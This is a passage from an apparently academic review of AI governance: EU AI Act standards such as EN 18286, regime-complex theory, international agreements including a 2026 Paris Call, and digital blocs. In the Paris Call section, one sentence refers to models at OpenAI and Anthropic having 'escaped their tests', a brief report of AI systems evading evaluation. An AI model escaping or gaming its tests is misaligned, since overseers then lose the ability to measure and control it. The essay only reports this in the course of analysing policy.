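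These standards combine two of Büthe and Mattli's four ways of setting a standard. A private committee writes the text, and a public agency decides whether it has legal effect. If the committee's work is inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and a single public agency would then be setting the standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so then but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. The possibility that the Commission will step in gives the committee a good reason to listen to the observers.

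The standards are late partly because the subject is complex and the committee is large. Smith adds in *What happened* that some of the law's requirements have no counterpart in existing international work. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure to speed up the work. A draft that wins approval at the enquiry stage can now skip the final vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). By Büthe and Mattli's reasoning, this makes early involvement even more valuable, because a group that first sees a draft at the enquiry can no longer expect to change the version that companies will use first.

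### A CV-screening system in two markets

Suppose a company sells employers in the EU and the United States software that ranks job applicants. This is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the company will have to meet duties that were postponed to December 2027. These include having a quality management system under Article 17, which is a set of documented procedures for developing, testing and monitoring its product.

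The law leaves the practical detail to a harmonised standard. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first such standard for the AI Act, on quality management. Its reference appeared in the *Official Journal* on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The company therefore has a recognised way to meet Article 17 more than a year before the duty applies.

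EN 18286 covers only part of what the company must do. CEN and CENELEC describe it as one of the first building blocks, alongside standards on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Good procedures also do not guarantee a fair ranking. The company has to check its data for bias, which may require information about applicants' ethnic origin or health that it could not normally use. The July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), permits the use of such information only where strictly necessary and where other data would not do. The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

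ISO and IEC had already published an international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, and adopting it in Europe would have saved the committee a good deal of work. But the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because it differs from the AI Act in how it understands "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. JTC 21 instead produced what Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls a "home-grown" European standard. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 may be able to reuse some of its procedures, but it cannot rely on that standard to satisfy Article 17.

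In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex, whether or not they use software. Some local rules deal with the software itself. In 2021, for example, New York City passed a law requiring an independent bias audit before employers use automated hiring tools. Hennessy and Mügge report that the Trump administration opposes "onerous" AI regulation but wants the country to lead in standard-setting. EN 18286 has no special legal status in the United States, but an American employer can still require a supplier by contract to follow it or ISO/IEC 42001.

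These rules do not conflict, but the company may have to prove similar things several times. Büthe and Mattli describe the same problem in car safety. American and European regulators required different crash-test dummies even after both sides helped agree on a "world" dummy in 2004, so manufacturers had to test their cars twice.

This example fits the theory only in part. If Europeans have an advantage in ISO and IEC, it is surprising that the EU had to reject an international standard and write its own. Timing may explain some of this, because ISO and IEC published their standard before the AI Act was final. A focal institution also matters less when the government of a large market can insist on its own standard.

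EN 18286 could still spread beyond Europe through competition between public authorities. A quality management system covers how a company works, and running separate procedures for each market would be expensive. An American supplier that wants European customers might therefore use the European standard throughout its business, even though no American authority requires it.

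## Comparison with regime-complex accounts

Büthe and Mattli studied companies and experts who write product standards. Other political scientists study regime complexes, which are sets of international institutions that make rules on the same subject, with none outranking the others. Since 2020, a number of scholars have applied the idea to AI.

### What the concept adds

A regime is a set of principles, rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow in an area such as trade. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor defined a regime complex as an array of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" that govern one subject.

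Their case was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes. For most of history anyone could use these freely, but during the 20th century governments turned them into property through at least five sets of international rules. One set, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires a minimum level of patent protection. Another, the Convention on Biological Diversity, promotes sharing the economic benefits of genetic resources. If a company patents a drug made from a rainforest flower, both sets affect who should profit, and governments had not agreed which took priority.

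Raustiala and Victor expected four things to follow from such an arrangement. Existing rules limit what negotiators can put in new ones. Governments go forum shopping, taking a question to whichever institution is most likely to give the answer they want. Rules contradict each other because different officials negotiate them on different timetables. Negotiators then use broad wording to cover the contradictions, and governments work out a solution in practice.

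Büthe and colleagues do not use the regime-complex framework. It applies where there are many institutions and two further conditions hold: their rules overlap, and nobody has the authority to settle a conflict between them. The AI Act and the EU's cybersecurity law meet only the first condition, since EU legislators could remove the duplication between them. The standards bodies come closer to meeting both, because no common authority ranks the AI standards of ISO and IEC above those of IEEE or the ITU.

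### One institution or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether a single international organisation should govern AI. They drew six considerations from the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

| Consideration | What happened elsewhere | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | WTO rules grew so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures | One institution |
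| Cost of taking part | Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, strained national governments | One institution |
| Speed and flexibility | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force | Several institutions |
| Wide membership or strict rules | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Several institutions |
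| Forum shopping | Rich countries moved intellectual property to the WTO over poorer countries' protests, but campaigners won a landmine ban by changing forum | Depends on the case |
| Coordination | Separate trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades | Depends on the case |

The best argument for a single institution is the damage that contradictory rules can do. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace ozone-depleting substances. Hydrofluorocarbons strongly warm the climate, and governments took almost three decades to amend the protocol.

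Companies that want to influence a single institution need to lobby in only one place, and if that institution fails, everything it covers fails with it. Several institutions can also be captured, because only powerful governments and companies can afford to send people to every forum. Cihon and colleagues also doubt that the countries leading in AI would join a strict global body, since those countries have the most to lose from its rules.

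They conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they want somebody to monitor whether the institutions contradict each other, whether they cooperate and whether they fill gaps. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether governance should be centralized. Six unweighted considerations cannot settle that question, and the historical cases differ from AI in ways that are hard to allow for.

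Their article contains one clear example of an AI proposal changing forums. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, and after an American veto at the G7, the talks moved to the OECD. The example shows that governments look for another forum when one is blocked, but not that the resulting rules are weaker. Cihon and colleagues say this point needs more research.

### Mapping and strengthening the institutions

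The panel became the Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020. A 2021 mapping of AI governance sorted this and other initiatives by whether governments or other actors drove them, and whether they worked within existing organisations or created new ones. Most worked within existing organisations, and the OECD was becoming the centre. It hosted the partnership's secretariat, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, had endorsed the OECD's AI principles.

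The mapping also found that governments and other actors shared the work fairly evenly. But it counted the EU and the OECD as "non-state" because their staff act with some independence, so this result depends partly on how actors were labeled. It did not examine what the initiatives required, so it could not show whether their rules agreed.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, reviewed the same landscape and called it a "weak" regime complex, because the institutions have some links but mostly work separately. They see no harm in this separation where the subjects have little in common, such as autonomous weapons and risk management in business, but they do when institutions draft ethical principles, where vague wording can hide opposite policies. For example, every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but China permits facial recognition that identifies people's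 ethnicity, while the EU was moving to ban facial recognition on grounds of fairness.

They distinguish two kinds of obstacle to stronger cooperation. Some come from rivalry between countries that have no common government and see AI as a source of advantage. For example, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate complained that American export controls on chips undermined cooperation. Other obstacles come from the institutions, which now have more members, harder problems and overlapping mandates.

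Roberts and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They argue that AI touches too many sectors and lacks the physical bottlenecks that make nuclear material controllable. But chips may be such a bottleneck. Weymouth (2025) reports in *Digital Disintegration* that Nvidia supplies 92% of the graphics processors in data centres and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does 65% of the world's contract chipmaking. An agency could try to control those chips, although it would miss systems that need few of them.

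They would rather have the existing institutions share information, agree on common goals and settle their disputes than create a new agency. The OECD could supply expert assessments, perhaps with a mandate from the G20, as it has done on international tax. They cite climate policy as a precedent. After the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009, governments turned from a single treaty towards action by cities, companies and countries. They admit that many of those actors broke their promises, so the precedent is better evidence that this approach is feasible than that it works.

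Klein and Patrick reach a similar position in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They start from the need to assess the science, set norms and standards, spread the benefits and protect collective security. Different institutions can do these jobs at the same time, with different members, and can begin before anyone has ratified a treaty. For instance, a scientific body could admit every country, while a security agreement might work only among a few.

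They also warn that the institutions may leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and that rival powers may set up competing bodies. They cite cyberspace as a cautionary example, where disagreement among the major powers produced extreme fragmentation. For this reason, they approve of Britain's decision to invite China to its 2023 AI Safety Summit.

The most recent account, Geith's (2026) handbook chapter *The AI governance regime complex*, maps AI institutions along the dimensions that scholars use for other regime complexes and compares them with institutions for other cross-border problems. Geith finds a variety of "nascent" and partially overlapping arrangements. These institutions have barely begun to make rules, so there has been little time for their rules to conflict.

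### Where Büthe and his co-authors differ

Büthe and colleagues count more kinds of rule-makers than a strict regime-complex account does. Raustiala and Victor built their concept around international agreements and treated national laws as an outside influence. That definition excludes the AI Act, although the Act binds companies far more tightly than any international text on AI. Later scholars have widened the concept. Roberts and colleagues include standards bodies and company-led groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which four large technology companies founded in 2023.

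The two approaches also treat private companies differently. The 2022 essay treats a dominant platform as a rule-maker in its own right, while Cihon and colleagues see companies mostly as participants who choose their forums. They noticed that leading AI companies sent representatives to the OECD's expert group but seemed to give the UN's work less priority. Roberts and colleagues think private rules will tend to be weak, since companies gain least from strict ones. They cite Access Now, a digital-rights group that left the industry-backed Partnership on AI in 2020 because it had seen no change in the member companies' attitudes.

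The explanations for having so many rule-makers also differ, but they complement each other. Büthe and colleagues point to the variety of AI applications and to governments' different goals. These factors do not explain why several organisations write standards on the same subject. The history of institutions explains this better, because these organisations existed before AI became important and each extended its existing work to cover it.

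The essay contains less on whether this dispersion does harm. Its proposal to govern the uses of AI is about what the rules should cover, whereas the regime-complex scholars seek a remedy in relations between institutions, through monitoring, shared expertise or a central body.

A regime-complex scholar could object that the essay does not explain what is likely to happen when the rules of ISO, the EU and the OECD differ. Büthe's co-authors could answer that they were introducing five articles and proposing research, and that Büthe and Mattli had already explained a good part of the competition between standard-setters. That answer is fair for standards, but it does not address conflicts between, say, a trade agreement and a human-rights convention.

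They could object in turn that the regime-complex approach concentrates on institutions with little power over AI. A contradiction between two voluntary declarations has no consequences for a company, but a national law or a dominant supplier's terms can shut it out of a market. Scholars can respond by adding national laws and companies to the complex, as some have begun to do. But if they add every rule-maker, the concept loses precision and becomes another long list. The concept works best for narrower questions, such as which bodies write standards for testing AI models and what happens when two of them disagree.

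Forum shopping would be a good test of that narrower approach. Roberts and colleagues say that the overlap among ISO, IEC, IEEE and the ITU lets companies shop for the standard they prefer. This is plausible, but they do not document a company doing so. A researcher would have to find proposals that failed in one body and follow them to another.

### International agreements since 2022

In 2022 Büthe and colleagues expected meaningful agreements on AI only among small groups of countries, and suggested that broad and serious cooperation might need a grave crisis. They did not define "meaningful", so a defender of the forecast could dismiss almost any agreement as too weak. A fairer test is whether an agreement binds its members and includes both the United States and China.

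The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is the best evidence against the forecast. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the binding treaty for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. So governments on both sides of the Atlantic could agree on a legal text despite their different approaches. But the treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and China took no part in the drafting. While the text was still a draft, Roberts and colleagues warned that countries had been slow to ratify earlier Council of Europe conventions, and that some outsiders had refused to join treaties they had not helped to write.

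The United Nations has the wide membership that the convention lacks. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Countries can therefore agree worldwide on forums to study and discuss AI, the first job on Klein and Patrick's list. Neither body can make binding rules, so their creation does not contradict the forecast. A nonbinding agreement with wide support may also lead to little action. Roberts and colleagues report that by March 2023, fewer than a quarter of the countries that backed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to apply its policy tools.

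The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 has fewer members and more specific promises. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but only nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, the call was open to new signatories. That may explain the extra governments but not the missing company.

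The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to share information on serious incidents. The developers among them also promise to have ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. That commitment applies to the stage at which the models at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests, a stage that EU law may not cover. But the declaration contains no penalties or deadlines, and developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

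The Paris Call closely fits the forecast, since it is a nonbinding agreement among a small group. It also supports the essay's wider view of who governs AI, because companies signed alongside governments and took on duties of their own. It does not yet show that any signatory will behave differently. The summer's incidents did not serve as the grave crisis the essay described, or at least they did not bring the two leading AI powers into this agreement.

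Two weeks later, Al Jazeera reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His call is evidence that he considers the existing arrangements inadequate, but not that governments will agree to a framework. His deadline of November 2027 will provide a harder test of the forecast.

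### Two or three digital blocs

The essay also forecast that rivalry could split the digital world into an American and a Chinese bloc, and perhaps a European one. Weymouth thinks a split is under way and traces it to the power of private companies. A few of them control the chips, computing capacity and advanced models that everybody else needs. International trade rules offer governments little help because they were designed to restrain governments. Each government therefore tries to gain control with its own measures, such as export restrictions or bans on foreign platforms. But no country has all the chips, energy, money and skilled people it needs, so governments also form "techno-blocs", selective alliances with companies and other governments.

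The three main strategies he describes match the essay's three possible blocs. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and has coordinated these restrictions with the Netherlands and Japan. China exports networks, surveillance systems and cloud services, and Weymouth cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. The EU has few leading AI companies, so it uses access to its large market to spread its rules.

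Weymouth's evidence is stronger for the split into blocs than for its cause. American chip controls are aimed at China, and rivalry between the two countries could explain them even if Nvidia had ten equal competitors. Weymouth accepts that many blocs form among countries that were already allies, but he argues that companies' abilities still shape these alliances. He cites the Dutch firm ASML, whose position in the chip supply chain makes the Netherlands a necessary partner. Both causes are probably at work, and Weymouth does not try to measure them separately.

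The blocs are also less separate than the forecast suggests. The United Arab Emirates is financing AI infrastructure with American companies, as well as data centres in France. Germany is developing an AI system for its public services with OpenAI but will run it in the cloud of SAP, a German company. American companies signed the Paris Call without their government.

The essay's scenario of blocs that share technical infrastructure looks less likely now, because the United States and China are competing to control two parts of it, chips and cloud services.
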